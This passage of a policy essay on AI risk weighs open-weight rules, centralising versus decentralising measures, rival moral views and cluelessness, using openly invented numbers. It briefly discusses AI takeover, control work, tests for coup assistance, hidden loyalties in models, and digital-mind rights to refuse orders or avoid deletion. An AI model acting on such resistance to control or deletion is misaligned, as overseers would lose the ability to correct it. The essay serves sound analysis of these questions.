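One case from 2026 suggests that open-weight models can help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly. Hugging Face is also a technology company with skilled staff, unlike most victims, and its attackers were apparently trying to understand a test, not to seize power.

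Weaker open models are probably a better check on prices than on coups. A company can't charge whatever it likes if customers can switch to a nearly equal model that is much cheaper. But a group planning a coup needs a large lead only briefly, and it would probably use models it hadn't released. If AI development sped up tenfold, a four-month lag would contain as much progress as 40 months do now, which would weaken open models as a check when people most needed one.

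Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which could gain from having good open models to build on, but he doesn't want openness at all costs. As an example of a company deciding too much, he cites a policy under which Anthropic could secretly worsen a product's answers when someone seemed to be using it to train a competitor. Anthropic adopted the policy in 2026 and reversed it after criticism. Konwinski also argues that open research improves safety because more people can find mistakes. The research commons he proposes would still have less money than the largest companies, so it might find their errors but be unable to match their power.

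In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, Asawa and Gonzalez argue that people don't have to choose between the two dangers in the title. Both work at the University of California, Berkeley, and they thank Konwinski for comments, so their agreement with him isn't independent. They argue that weaker open models avoid the safety problem but leave power where it is. They also argue that governments wouldn't accept open models as strong as the best closed ones, because nobody can enforce safeguards on open models. They propose permanent public-interest institutions, funded by governments, companies and philanthropists, whose researchers would study the best models under secure conditions without publishing the weights. They compare these researchers to the independent scientists who understood nuclear weapons well enough to challenge government policy without knowing every secret.

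This would spread knowledge without an irreversible release, and it seems better suited to dangerous models than either extreme. But it would spread expertise more than power, because the researchers could warn the public about a company but couldn't run its model if the company cut off their access. University researchers would also receive much of the funding, and whoever appointed the institutions' leaders would decide who counted as trustworthy.

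### The profile of open-weights rules

A rule against publishing the weights of the most capable models probably improves the odds of survival slightly for models like those of early 2026, and more as models become better at hacking or biology. It probably worsens the trajectory, because it leaves the best models with fewer companies and governments. The harm is probably smaller than supporters of openness claim, because chips are already concentrated.

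In the invented example with four outcomes, suppose that publishing a capable model adds one percentage point to the chance of extinction and one to the chance of rule by AI. Publishing does good only if it also lowers the chance of rule by a few by more than about 2.5 points, assuming the remaining probability goes to shared rule. A ban that prevented both increases would do good only if it raised the chance of rule by a few by less than about 2.5 points. If foreign developers would publish an equally capable model anyway in four cases out of five, a national ban would remove only a fifth of the danger, and that limit would fall to about 0.5 points.

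A national ban is therefore hard to justify while other countries keep publishing similar models, unless it helps persuade them to stop. The case for a ban would be much stronger if a trial like that of Hong and colleagues found that current models let beginners complete the whole sequence, or if China adopted strict controls and the only strong open models left were American. It would be weaker if a few companies pulled so far ahead that nobody outside them could judge what their models were doing, while open models were still good enough to help people resist.

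## Which verdicts hold under rival moral views?

So far, the verdicts on the six interventions rest on one set of invented values, in which shared rule is worth four times as much as rule by a few people and rule by AI is worth almost nothing. People with other moral views would choose other values. The table below keeps the probabilities from the four-outcome example and changes only the values. **All of them are invented**, and each row has its own scale, so only the signs can be compared between rows.

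| Moral view | Extinction | Rule by AI | Rule by a few | Shared rule | Centralising measure | Decentralising measure | Centralising helps if rule by a few is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base values | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.0028 | +0.0052 | 0.085 |
| Only people now alive count | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | +0.030 | −0.007 | 0.425 |
| Suffering-focused | 0 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.03 | −0.0063 | +0.0046 | −0.021 |
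| AI successors count as much as humans | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.010 | +0.007 | 0.175 |

The last column depends on the size of the shifts. The centralising measure raises the probability of rule by a few by eight points. It lowers the probability of rule by AI by four points, shared rule by three and extinction by one. Extinction is worth zero in every row, so the measure helps if rule by a few is worth more than three-eighths of the value of shared rule plus half the value of rule by AI. Rule by a few is worth that much only on the view that counts people now alive.

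### Are more good lives always better?

The base values suit a total view, on which a future is better the more well-being it contains. The best argument for this view is that if one happy life is good, a second is good for the same reason, whenever and wherever it happens. On this view, most of the possible value lies in settling distant stars and using their energy well, so even a pleasant future can fall far short. In Tremlett's symposium, John guessed that a space-faring civilisation would by default achieve about 0.0001% of the value it could, because people would mostly use the energy to make copies of themselves or "digital slaves". On that estimate, adding one percentage point to the chance of achieving 1% of the possible value would be 100 times as valuable as avoiding extinction.

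MacAskill objects to the strict total view by describing a future he calls Common-sense Eutopia. A large, happy population lives in peace on a restored Earth, understands all of science, never leaves the solar system and dies out with the Sun in about five billion years. Civilisation could reach about 10²² stars, so a strict total view would give up this paradise for a gamble that has slightly more than a 1 in 10²² chance of filling them all and otherwise ends in extinction. He finds this wild. But he also thinks that views on which extra value counts for less and less have serious problems, and he isn't excited about any theory.

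If value does tail off, a competent dictator who kept everyone comfortable might achieve much of it. If rule by a few is worth 0.5, shared rule 0.9 and rule by AI still 0.02, the centralising measure adds 0.012 to expected value and the decentralising one adds 0.006. So the case against centralising can fail even for someone who cares about every future generation.

### What if only people now alive count?

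Person-affecting views hold that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody. On the narrowest version, only people who already exist count, so death harms the person who dies, but nobody is harmed by never being born. Bostrom takes this stance in his paper on timing and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them.

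Rule by a few has an invented value of 0.8 on this view because a ruler with superintelligent medicine could share it at little cost. If the ruler kept it from most people and the value fell below 0.425, centralising would do harm on this view too.

The acceptable risk under this view depends on how much life people stand to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that Bostrom assumes people have left, launching it would raise life expectancy only if the chance of killing everyone were below a third, rather than below 97%. Better medicine before superintelligence would also make waiting less risky. In Bostrom's example, if people could foresee a 90% fall in age-related decline within five years, a 50-year delay would expose most people to less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

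The standard objection is that this view gives future generations no weight. It would justify a plan that gave everyone alive 1,400 good years and left a ruined planet to anyone born later. Bostrom told critics that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament". Many people who focus on the long-term future also seem to act partly on this view. John told Tremlett's symposium that he spends more of his own resources on preventing extinction than on improving the future, partly because "I'd really prefer not to die in my 30s".

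### Making people happy without making happy people

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher who was also a guest at Tremlett's symposium, holds an asymmetric person-affecting view. He doesn't think that creating happy people makes the world better for their sake, but he thinks it can be good to prevent bad lives, and if future people will exist, he wants their lives to go well. On this view, preventing extinction saves the billions of people alive today, while improving the future could help an astronomical number of their descendants, so he prioritizes improving the future.

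MacAskill objected that almost anything people do now changes who will be born, so it makes no particular future person better off. St Jules answered that if Alice's life would be better than Bob's, it can be better for Alice to exist than for Bob to exist, even if it isn't better for either to exist than for neither to. On his view, the advantage of shared rule over extinction is mainly that it saves present people. Its advantage over rule by a few also includes how much better the lives of everyone born later would be. His view therefore needs more than one row of the table.

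Mogensen replied with four imaginary outcomes. The numbers show how well each person's life goes, and a dash means that the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B and C seem equally good, because each contains three people with lives at 5, 2 and 2. C and D contain the same people and both have a total welfare of 9. Mogensen judges D better because he takes its total to be higher, but his argument works as long as D is at least as good as C, and therefore as B. So if B is better than A, D must be too. But D is A with one extra happy person, so if adding happy people is neutral, D can't be better than A. Anyone who accepts neutrality therefore has to accept what Mogensen calls an absurd conclusion, that B is not better than A even though it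 replaces a life not worth living with two good ones.

St Jules found the example "pretty compelling", but took it as a reason to doubt that there is a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst. He cares about what is better or worse for each individual, and allows the ranking to change with the options available. Mogensen doubts that this helps, since outcomes can come about without anybody choosing them. Lukas Gloor, another participant, defended rankings that depend on the options. He argued that a poor family does nothing wrong by raising a child in hardship, but a millionaire who gives a child the same upbringing does, because the millionaire could easily have done better. If Gloor is right, a civilisation with advanced AI would owe the minds it creates far more than people have ever been able to give their children.

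### What if preventing suffering comes first?

Suffering-focused views prioritize preventing misery over creating happiness. The strongest argument for them is that a torture victim gains nothing from other people's pleasure, however great. John described a weaker form of this intuition in Tremlett's symposium. The idea of creating as much pleasure as possible doesn't move him, but creating as much suffering as possible sounds awful to him.

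Every future with sentient beings contains some suffering, so all three survival outcomes get negative values. Rule by a few gets the worst value because nobody can stop a cruel ruler. Rule by AI gets a slightly better value than shared rule on the guess that an indifferent AI would create fewer beings that suffer, though this is far from certain. The centralising measure loses 0.0080 by making rule by a few more likely and regains 0.0017 by making the other two survival outcomes less likely, for the net loss of 0.0063 shown in the table.

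The usual objection is that a painless end to all life would then be the best possible outcome, which nearly everyone rejects. Milder versions of the view let a life's happiness outweigh some of its suffering. John also gives an empirical reason for putting less effort into preventing vast suffering. He expects only a very small part of what our descendants do to cause any. That would bring the three negative values closer to zero but wouldn't change their order. A small share of a very large civilisation could also still contain more suffering than all of history.

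### Can risk aversion count against survival?

Richard Pettigrew reaches a similarly bleak conclusion in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022) without giving suffering any special weight. He starts from Lara Buchak's theory of choice, which allows for risk aversion. For example, a birdwatcher might choose between a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second offers 50 on average, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

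Expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak instead applies a function R to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome. If R(p) = p^n and n is greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight than their probability and good ones get less. At n = 1.5, the birdwatcher would trade the even chance of 100 species for a guaranteed 35 or so.

Pettigrew considers a donation to a fund that works for a long and happy future. The donation makes human survival slightly more likely, but some of the futures in which humanity survives because of it are miserable. In the table, one unit of value is a year of extremely happy human life, and ε is one in ten billion.

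| Future | Value | Probability now | Change from the donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | One in a million | +3ε |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest | +2ε |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | One in a thousand | −6ε |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | One in a billion | +ε |

The donation has an expected value of about two billion happy years, because it adds three times as much probability to the happy future as to the miserable one. At n = 1.5, the extra chance of misery gets a weight of 1.5ε. The extra chance of happiness gets only 1.5 × √(10⁻⁶) × 3ε, or 0.0045ε, because R heavily discounts small chances of the best outcome. The donation now looks harmful, and Pettigrew concludes that a risk-averse donor should prefer a charity that works for a peaceful end to humanity. He extends this conclusion to everyone, arguing that people making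 choices for future generations should give extra weight to the risk-averse members of those generations, just as a climber leading a roped group up a dangerous slope should give extra weight to the members who would rather turn back.

His result depends heavily on the assumption that a happy future has a one-in-a-million chance. With that chance, any n above about 1.08 is enough, which is very little risk aversion. If the happy future had a 50% chance, n would have to exceed about 2.6. At that level of risk aversion, the birdwatcher would choose 17 certain species over a 50% chance of 100.

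*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) raises three objections. One is that the climber's duty to turn back may come from a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, which has nothing to do with averaging attitudes to risk. Another is that today's choices affect what attitudes future people will have. A couple might choose between having a child now, who would grow up cautious and face a gamble between a very happy and a very unhappy life, and having a different child later, who would grow up to love risk and whose life would certainly be satisfactory. If the parents judge by the attitude of the child they are going to have, then whichever option they choose, the other will seem right.

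The third objection matters most for AI. Even someone who most wants to avoid a miserable future should first try to prevent its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh point out that, whatever one's attitude to risk, shifting probability from a miserable future to a good one is better than shifting the same amount to extinction. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully, and violent attempts might make a miserable future more likely.

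In the four-outcome example, risk aversion supports their advice. Suppose one ruler in 20 is a sadist whose rule is worth −1, and the others' rule is worth about 0.105, which keeps the average at 0.05. At n = 1.5, the centralising measure loses 0.0036 instead of 0.0028, and the decentralising one gains 0.0065 instead of 0.0052. Moving one percentage point of probability from extinction to human control still adds about 0.0018. Because good futures are likely in this example, risk aversion is a reason to guard against tyranny but not to give up on survival.

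### What if AI systems matter morally?

In the last row of the table, rule by AI is worth as much as shared human rule. The best argument for this is that moral worth depends on what a being can experience or care about, not on its species or what it is made of. If an AI's life can go well or badly, a civilisation of flourishing AIs would be a good one, even if its origins were sad.

The usual doubt is whether AI systems would experience anything. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill was at least 80% confident that there would be many conscious AIs after an AI takeover. Colbourn doubted this because AI shares neither biology nor evolutionary history with people. Moorhouse replied that he thinks the octopus is conscious, although its last common ancestor with vertebrates was a simple worm. Either consciousness evolved more than once or that worm already had it, in which case about 1,000 nerves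 might be enough for consciousness. David Manheim thought that AI developers would probably end up with systems that feel nothing, because such systems would be simpler and more useful.

Octopuses and people both have nerves, so the comparison shows at most that different brains can be conscious, and leaves open whether chips can be. Conscious AIs also might not live well. If rule by AI is worth 0.20 when the AIs are conscious and 0 when they aren't, MacAskill's 80% probability that they are conscious gives it an expected value of 0.16, just above the 0.15 average for human control in the base row. But if conscious AIs would typically do half as well as people who share power, the expected value falls to 0.08, and human control is again clearly better.

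AI's moral status can also directly lower the value of human control. JackM, a commenter at Tremlett's symposium, pointed out that people may create digital minds mainly to use them, which could make those minds suffer. He also saw a real chance that people's moral concern would keep widening to include digital minds, and couldn't say which outcome was more likely. If people treated AI workers badly enough to halve the value of shared rule, human control would be worth about 0.083 on average instead of 0.15.

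Some safety measures would also do more harm if models can suffer. Evaluators put models in stressful situations, such as a threat of shutdown or deletion, and interpretability researchers delete parts of a model's internal activity to see what happens. These experiments would need a justification, as experiments on animals do. Tests involve few copies compared with the number that serve customers, so the total harm is probably small. Training away a model's reluctance affects every copy, and it might silence an objection that deserved an answer. Publishing weights lets anyone mistreat a model in private, and no later law could recall every copy. A pause would give people time to find out whether AI systems feel anything before they create billions more.

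### Which interventions survive a change of view?

The next table breaks the two measures into simpler shifts of one percentage point of probability each. Any probability shifted to human control is split between rule by a few and shared rule in their present proportions.

| Move | Base values | Only people now alive | Suffering-focused | AI successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From extinction to human control | +0.0015 | +0.0093 | −0.0005 | +0.0015 |
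| From rule by AI to human control | +0.0013 | +0.0083 | −0.0003 | −0.0005 |
| From rule by a few to shared rule | +0.0015 | +0.0020 | +0.0007 | +0.0015 |

Only the last move is good on all four views, and five of the six interventions include measures that mainly make that move. Safety culture has the most, including whistleblower protection, a legal duty to report incidents, and checks that also bind executives. Evaluations include tests for whether a model would assist a coup, and outside auditors who can publish what they find. Interpretability includes independent inspection of models for hidden loyalties, and compute governance includes joint verification and a shared register of large clusters. For a pause, only the preparations qualify, such as inspectors who answer to several governments.

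Tests also help people who want superintelligence soon. In one version of Bostrom's model, developers test a system repeatedly as they make it safer, launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This does better than fixing a launch date in advance, even if the model counts only people alive now. He adds that it works only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

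The views disagree sharply about how long a pause should be, because many people now alive would die before a long one ended. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, those who give moral weight only to people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive sooner than it otherwise would. St Jules's view might justify a long pause if the time were used to improve the lives of people and AIs who will exist anyway.

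The verdict on chip export controls also depends on the moral view. If the leading country were certain to slow down, then on the view that counts only people now alive, the controls could move about 17 points from shared rule to rule by a few before they did harm, compared with about 3.5 on the base values. On the other two views, the controls do harm even if they move no power, because they replace rule by AI with human control that is worth less on average.

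The verdict on open weights also depends on the moral view. Suppose, as in the earlier case, that publishing a capable model adds one point each to the probabilities of extinction and rule by AI, and any remaining probability goes to shared rule. On the base values, publishing does good if it also lowers the probability of rule by a few by more than about 2.5 points. The threshold rises to 9.5 points if only people now alive count, and falls to about 1.3 if AI successors count as much as humans. On the suffering-focused values there is no threshold, because extinction and rule by AI are both less bad than the futures they replace.

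OscarD, a commenter at Tremlett's symposium, had trouble finding important work whose priority would change much between someone focused on preventing extinction and someone focused on improving the future. More caution and wisdom in the move to superintelligence would serve both. But he thought that someone focused on improving the future would find methods for controlling AI less promising and work on the rights of digital minds more promising. Those two kinds of work can conflict, since a right to refuse orders or avoid deletion would limit what developers could do to a model they feared.

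## Can anyone tell whether an intervention helps on balance?

People who agree on how good every outcome would be may still be unable to tell whether an intervention makes the good ones more likely. Holden Karnofsky thinks this is normal for work on AI. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin asked whether someone could be 60% sure that a well-defined AI safety project would do more good than harm, or only 51% sure. Karnofsky thought even 51% was too high and put the chance at "50+ε%", where ε is very small. He accepted that his own work might turn out to do harm.

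### Why the odds might be close to even

One of Karnofsky's reasons for doubt is that most AI policies either concentrate power or spread it, and either could be the wrong direction. A policy therefore has nearly an even chance of doing harm. Technical research has the same problem, because governments watch what researchers find. If alignment starts to look easy, for instance, legislators may see less reason to restrict AI companies.

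People also do harm by accident. Karnofsky has heard many stories of good safety researchers who annoyed the wrong person. He thinks this is a bigger problem in AI than in global health because nearly everyone wants fewer children to die, while some group always wants the opposite of whatever you are trying to do about AI.

He thinks a larger difficulty is that his estimate covers effects over billions of years. The more future beings people count, the less they can tell whether their work helps. Wiblin suggested that over 20 to 50 years the odds for alignment, interpretability and security work were nearer 60/40, though he thought most of this work would probably make no difference. Karnofsky largely agreed, but said most people don't go into AI safety for effects on that scale. He would be just as unsure about malaria nets if he had to count their effects on every future generation.

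Odds this close to even greatly reduce a project's expected value. If the possible good and harm are equally large, a project with 60/40 odds has 20% of the expected value it would have if it were sure to help (0.6 − 0.4), and one with 51/49 odds has 2%. This is why Karnofsky thinks AI is probably the most important cause to work on, but not by orders of magnitude. But if the possible good were twice as large as the possible harm, even a project with a 45% chance of helping would be worth doing.

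A whole field can be more likely to help on balance than any one project in it. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all work on AI safety would have only a 51% chance of helping, and Karnofsky agreed, because many people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose projects are independent, and each does one unit of good with a 51% chance and one unit of harm otherwise. A thousand of them would do more good than harm about 73% of the time, and ten thousand about 98% of the time. But if all ten thousand centralised power, and the only question were whether centralising was a mistake, they would either all help or all do harm, and the chance of helping would still be 51%.

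### How could a whole field do harm?

In June 2026, one AI safety writer listed ways the field as a whole might be making things worse. Bad regulation or a push for controls could raise the risk of war between great powers, and activism could turn people against the cause. Research meant for safety may have made models more capable, and concern about AI safety contributed, to varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Weak research can make companies look safer than they are, and the field may become less honest as it grows. AI systems might come to resent the people who control them, and if those systems matter morally, controlling them could be a serious wrong.

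The writer still tentatively estimated about a 60% chance that AI safety work had done more good than harm so far. This is compatible with Karnofsky's figure, which is for one person's lasting effect rather than a whole field's record. People already knew of every danger on the list, in principle, several years earlier. They may have found most of the large ones, or they may only be slow to think of new ones.

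### What cluelessness means

Anthony DiGiovanni, who compiled *Quotes*, doubts that anyone can weigh an intervention's dangers against its benefits precisely enough to judge it good or bad "without making an arbitrary call". Philosophers call this problem cluelessness.

With ordinary uncertainty, such as a bet on a die, people know the possible results and the chance of each. In 2016, the philosopher Hilary Greaves described two harder situations. In simple cluelessness, an act could have unknown effects, but nobody has any reason to expect them to be good rather than bad. For example, helping a stranger across a road might change which people are born centuries from now. It seems safe to ignore such effects. In complex cluelessness, there are definite reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them, as with a pause in AI development. In 2021, Mogensen argued that people who care most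 about the distant future may be unable to say whether giving to a malaria charity does more good than giving to one that grants wishes to sick children.

*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) extends this to every choice someone makes for the good of all. DiGiovanni argues that to prefer one action on those grounds, you need reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would prefer it too. He argues that nobody has such a reason, because everyone's picture of the consequences is too coarse. Nobody can describe the possible futures in detail, and some futures haven't occurred to anyone. He calls these two problems together unawareness.

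*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replaces a single estimate of an action's value with a range of defensible ones. One action is better than another only if it comes out ahead on every estimate in the range. This allows for actions that can't be compared, which is different from their being equally good. A tiny extra benefit would break an exact tie, but it wouldn't help someone who can't compare the actions at all.

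The two invented measures illustrate this rule. Suppose nobody can estimate the value of rule by a few more precisely than between 0.04 and 0.12, and every other number stays the same.

| Value of rule by a few | Centralising measure | Decentralising measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.0036 | +0.0058 |
| 0.08 | −0.0004 | +0.0034 |
| 0.12 | +0.0028 | +0.0010 |

The decentralising measure is better than doing nothing across the whole range. The centralising measure is better than doing nothing at one end of the range and worse at the other, so nobody can say whether it helps. But above about 0.107, the centralising measure is better than the decentralising one, so the rule gives no reason to choose the decentralising measure over the centralising one, even though only the decentralising measure reliably helps.

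DiGiovanni's example is work on AI control. He considers futures ruled by rogue AI, fairly kind people, or fairly cruel people, and all other futures. In each row of the table, he changes one assumption, which reverses the sign of the result. He says he pulled all the numbers "out of thin air" because nobody has better ones.

| Assumption | First version | Effect of control work | Second version | Effect of control work |
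|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a future ruled by kind people | 2.0 | +0.0058 | 0.2 | −0.0122 |
| Change in the chance of rule by rogue AI | Down 0.5 points | +0.0005 | Up 0.5 points | −0.0045 |
| Where the probability taken from rogue AI goes | All to rule by kind people | +0.0010 | A fifth to rule by kind people, the rest to other futures | −0.0003 |

Control work could make rule by rogue AI more likely, as in the second row, if it made companies complacent. The first row is less convincing. It values rule by rogue AI at 0.7, so its second version assumes that kind people would do less than a third as well as a rogue AI. DiGiovanni treats the values of the different futures as independent to keep the model simple. But some reasons kind people might waste the future, such as the difficulty of turning resources into anything of great value, would also apply to an AI. If the values rise and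 fall together, some of his combinations are implausible and his ranges are too wide.

### Can better evidence settle the question?

The simplest reply is that some effects are larger and better supported by evidence than others. The Australian case is good evidence that governments can be slow to learn about AI incidents, and a legal duty to report them would help. The same duty seems unlikely to do much to help a coup. DiGiovanni accepts intuitive judgements when people understand how something works and have often succeeded in similar cases. He would say that these conditions hold for judgements about the next few years, but not about the whole future.

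MacAskill replies that effects nobody can foresee are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that people have some information about these effects, but that it conflicts. He argues that each newly discovered danger should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, and he sees no principled way to decide by how much.

A competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). DiGiovanni judged them with Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, and no essay significantly changed his mind. This is weak evidence for the argument, because DiGiovanni was judging critiques of his own work and credits Clifton with some of its main points. The prizewinning essays gave three different replies.

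Elliott Thornley argued that some choices can be criticised even if this argument holds. Suppose a centralising measure is worth +4 if losing control of AI is the greater danger and −4 if coups are, a decentralising measure is worth the reverse, and a weak compromise is worth −1 either way. Neither measure beats the compromise in both cases. But tossing a coin between the two measures has an expected value of 0 in both, so the compromise is a mistake whichever danger is greater. Clifton liked Thornley's argument but thought it offered little guidance, because an action can be the best on one defensible estimate and terrible on another.

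Magnus Vinding proposed judging actions by degree. One of his formulas divides the gap between the midpoints of two actions' ranges by half their combined width, so a score of 1 means that the ranges barely touch. For the two invented measures, the score is 0.0038 ÷ 0.0056, or about 0.68 in favour of decentralising. Clifton objected that nobody knows exactly where such ranges end. If rule by a few might be worth as much as 0.16, the score falls to about 0.12.

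The third essay defends a version of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on effects that people can judge. For AI safety, that would probably mean giving most weight to people alive today, who gain most clearly from survival. DiGiovanni thinks bracketing is promising but doubts that it will give much practical guidance, because even a donation to a malaria charity seems likely to help some people in the distant future and harm others.

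In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West argues that a surprising new argument often just combines facts people already had. On this view, an estimate is like an unfinished calculation that people can use while they keep working on it. *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026) starts with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, then adds complications one at a time to see where a justified preference becomes arbitrary. Whether a duty to report incidents helps is probably clearer than whether a national ban on open weights does, because the ban's value depends on how other countries respond.

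Even if DiGiovanni is right, people still have reasons to act. He says his argument undermines only choices based on the total good of everyone who will ever live, and doesn't affect reasons such as honesty and compassion. An engineer could still report a dangerous model because hiding it would be wrong.

### What happens if a government adopts both measures?

A government that can't tell which danger is greater could adopt a centralising measure and a decentralising one together. If the effects of the two invented measures add up, the chance of extinction doesn't change and rule by AI becomes three percentage points less likely, while rule by a few becomes two points more likely and shared rule one point more likely. On the base values, this adds 0.0024 to expected value. Decentralising alone adds more, 0.0052, but the combination is a safer choice if nobody knows how bad rule by a few would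 be.

| Value of rule by a few | Decentralising alone | Both measures | Decentralising plus three-quarters of centralising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | +0.0058 | +0.0022 | +0.0031 |
| 0.08 | +0.0034 | +0.0030 | +0.0031 |
| 0.12 | +0.0010 | +0.0038 | +0.0031 |

In the last column, the centralising measure adds six points to the chance of rule by a few, and the decentralising one subtracts six. The package's value then doesn't depend on how good or bad rule by a few would be, so people who disagree about that could support the same package. This assumes that three-quarters of a measure has three-quarters of the effect.

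The package doesn't remove every disagreement about values. It loses about 0.0001 under suffering-focused values and 0.0005 under the view that AI successors count as much as humans. These losses are tiny compared with the losses from centralising alone, but someone who held either view would have no reason to support the package.

Pairing can also fail if the two measures don't take effect together. On the base values, the package would do harm if a government adopted the centralising measure in full but the decentralising one had less than about 54% of its expected effect. For example, a legislature might license large computing clusters this year and put off paying for the public research centre meant to balance them. It could reduce this risk by passing both in one law and making the licensing powers lapse if the centre's funding stopped. Some measures also undo each other. Open weights,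 for instance, would let people outside the licensed clusters run the most capable models.

### Can a better design remove the side effect?

Sometimes a different version of one measure avoids the need for a second. Karnofsky distinguishes security that prevents theft of a model from security that prevents tampering with it. If only three of ten companies with similar models prevent theft, thieves can steal from the other seven, so the world is hardly safer. But if those three prevent tampering instead, the world still has three models it can trust even if attackers tamper with the other seven.

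Protection against tampering also helps with both dangers. It makes it harder for a plotter to give a model a hidden loyalty, and harder for a misaligned AI to do the same while helping to build its successor. It doesn't require fewer companies either. Wiblin raised the possibility that countries would race less if they feared that rivals had sabotaged their models, so better protection could speed up the race. Karnofsky thought they might take the risk and race anyway. Protection therefore isn't certain to help, but this objection depends on a guess about how governments would respond to the fear of sabotage.

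Karnofsky also wonders whether countries should aim to get through the arrival of advanced AI without large changes in who holds power. Different societies could then keep living in different ways, and governments might find this easier to agree on than a plan for the "good guys" to win. A government could judge a safety measure by whether it would leave rivals, courts and citizens roughly as powerful as before.

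### Is it safer to keep options open?

Wiblin suggested preparing policies in both directions, so that governments could respond to whichever threat turned out to be larger. This suggestion prompted Karnofsky's warning that giving a government an option isn't neutral.

A person who gains an option can decline to use it, so having it usually does no harm. Giving a government an option is different because other people will decide when to use it. Suppose a power to halt AI training would add 0.006 to expected value if officials used it well and subtract 0.012 if they abused it (both invented numbers). Creating the power would help only if the chance of good use were above two-thirds.

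Whether a step is reversible depends on who has to act to reverse it. A power that expires unless the legislature renews it will end if nobody acts. A permanent power lasts until whoever holds it gives it up or someone takes it away, and advanced AI could make taking it away much harder. A developer that delays publishing a model's weights can still publish them later, but it can't undo publishing them. But the delay gives whoever has the model more time to build a lead.

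DiGiovanni doubts that leaving decisions to better-informed people in the future avoids cluelessness, because nobody can foresee all the effects of doing that either. His objection is stronger against the general advice to wait than against an expiry date, which at least makes one known danger less likely to become permanent.

### Would different priorities lead to different work?

Uncertainty about which effect matters more would be less of a problem if both priorities led to the same work. At the 2025 symposium, OscarD had difficulty finding work that only one side would choose, which suggests that the two priorities often do. In Tremlett's discussion thread, Peter Wildeford argued that they aren't as distinct as people think. He wrote that human extinction is very hard to cause and that much practical work on global catastrophes also guards against many other threats. David Manheim replied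 by asking about a superintelligence, which might be able to cause extinction much more easily.

The overlap isn't surprising, since a serious illness can kill people or leave them worse off for life, and preventing it is worthwhile for both reasons. But people may also believe too readily that the work they already do serves every purpose, and OscarD called the overlap possibly suspicious. One test is to ask which projects they would drop if their priorities changed. Someone who stopped putting extinction first would care less about asteroids, supervolcanoes and the control research OscarD mentioned.

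The two priorities also attract different allies, since more people want to prevent extinction than want to shape the distant future. In Tremlett's symposium, John said that attempts to change who holds power today meet opposition from people who want that power. He thought this was a reason to prefer changes that affect only who holds power in the future, because most powerful people care much less about that. One example might be rules about who may own other star systems, if governments agreed on them before anyone could reach one.

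Among the six interventions, the two sides would probably support many of the same measures, such as incident reporting and independent audits. They would disagree more about centralising versions of the others. In the four-outcome example, the centralising measure makes survival more likely but lowers the average value of the futures that follow. The decentralising measure lowers the chance of survival by 2.7% of its present value but raises the average value by 7.3%. Someone who considered only survival would choose the centralising measure, while someone who considered only the quality of the future would choose the decentralising one. The two sides could campaign together for chip licensing for years and disagree only once a draft law specified which office would issue the licences.
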